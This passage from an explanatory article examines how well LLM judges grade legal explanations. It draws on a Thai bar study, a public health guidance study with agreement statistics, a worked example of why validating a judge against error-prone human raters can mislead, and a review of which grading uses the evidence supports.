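LLM judges may also fail to reproduce a minority view among experts. In the Thai bar study, one of three examiners gave very low marks to three answers that omitted the decisive section of the statute. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models grade the same answers. Twenty-two scored them in or near the majority's range, and three fell between the two views. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came closer to the minority than all the other models, including more capable ones, but even it did not consistently give such low marks.

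Researchers who choose the judge that agrees best with a panel reinforce this tendency, because a judge that shared the minority view would score worse. Using several judges may not help. Three leading models agreed with one another more than the examiners did (alpha of 0.77 versus 0.36) because they shared the majority's reading. If one lawyer's dissent is the only sign of a serious error, a panel of models could easily miss it.

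### The hardest criterion to automate

In their study of British public health guidance, Feldman and colleagues compared GPT-OSS with two expert reviewers on 100 answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa:

| Criterion | Between the reviewers | Judge and Reviewer 1 | Judge and Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
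| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

On faithfulness, the AI judge agreed with the two reviewers about as much as they agreed with each other. On factual consistency, its agreement with either reviewer could have been due to chance. The reviewers agreed with each other less on clarity than on factual consistency, although Feldman and colleagues call factual consistency the hardest criterion for both people and the judge.

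Faithfulness meant adding nothing to the guidance, and factual consistency meant conveying its intended meaning accurately. An extra sentence may be easier for a judge to detect than a subtle change in meaning, such as "a high chance" replacing "substantial certainty" in the chair story. The reviewers and the judge had the relevant guidance. Without such a text, checking whether a legal explanation is true would probably be even harder.

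### Validating a judge on ratings that miss errors

All these comparisons treat human ratings as the standard, but raters miss errors. An AI judge that finds a real error the raters missed will appear wrong, and one that misses the same errors as the raters will appear accurate.

Suppose 12 of 100 explanations contain an error. Three lawyers find four errors each, all different, and raise no false alarms. Two judges then take the alternative annotator test with no allowance, as in LEXAM:

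| Judge | Closer than the left-out lawyer | Tied | Farther away | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 4 | 96 | 0 | Passes |
| Finds all 12 errors | 0 | 100 | 0 | Does not pass |

The judge that approves everything wins on the four explanations that the left-out lawyer flagged, because the other two lawyers approved them. Four wins and no losses are just enough for statistical significance, and the result is the same whichever lawyer is left out. The perfect judge only ties, so no advantage shows up.

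The example is extreme. Calderon and colleagues propose a variant of their test for cases where most labels are the same, and Omar and colleagues advise against using theirs when human agreement is below 0.2; here alpha is about −0.04. Even when human agreement is high, a judge that shared the lawyers' mistakes could pass both tests.

Researchers should test an AI judge on explanations with planted errors and on sound ones, just as they would test a rater, and report its detection and false alarm rates. A lawyer should also look up every error that only the AI judge reported.

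### Which uses the evidence supports

Nagl's October 2026 review of legal grading reaches a different conclusion for each use:

| Use | Nagl's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Feedback on practice exams | The strongest case, though nobody has tested whether feedback from a model improves learning in law |
| Comparing AI models | Well supported if experts write the rubric and researchers validate the judge against legal experts |
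| Second reader for graded exams | Plausible but barely tested |
| Grading for credit without an examiner | No study validates it, and German and EU law pose separate obstacles |

Nagl works on rubric-based judges and acknowledges that this may bias the review.

A study that compares the average accuracy of several models' explanations is closest to the use of LLM judges for comparing AI models. A publisher deciding whether one explanation is safe to release is more like an examiner, because a good average doesn't help the reader of a false text. An LLM judge can still help the publisher as a second reader. Nagl reports that when researchers reviewed the largest differences between a professor's grades and a model's on American law exams, they found mistakes by both.

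Researchers who use a judge should run it several times on a sample of the texts, because its scores can change between runs. They should also record the exact model version and repeat the validation whenever it changes. Nagl cites a study in which model updates shifted a judge's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Such a shift could make explanations appear to improve or decline when only the judge had changed.
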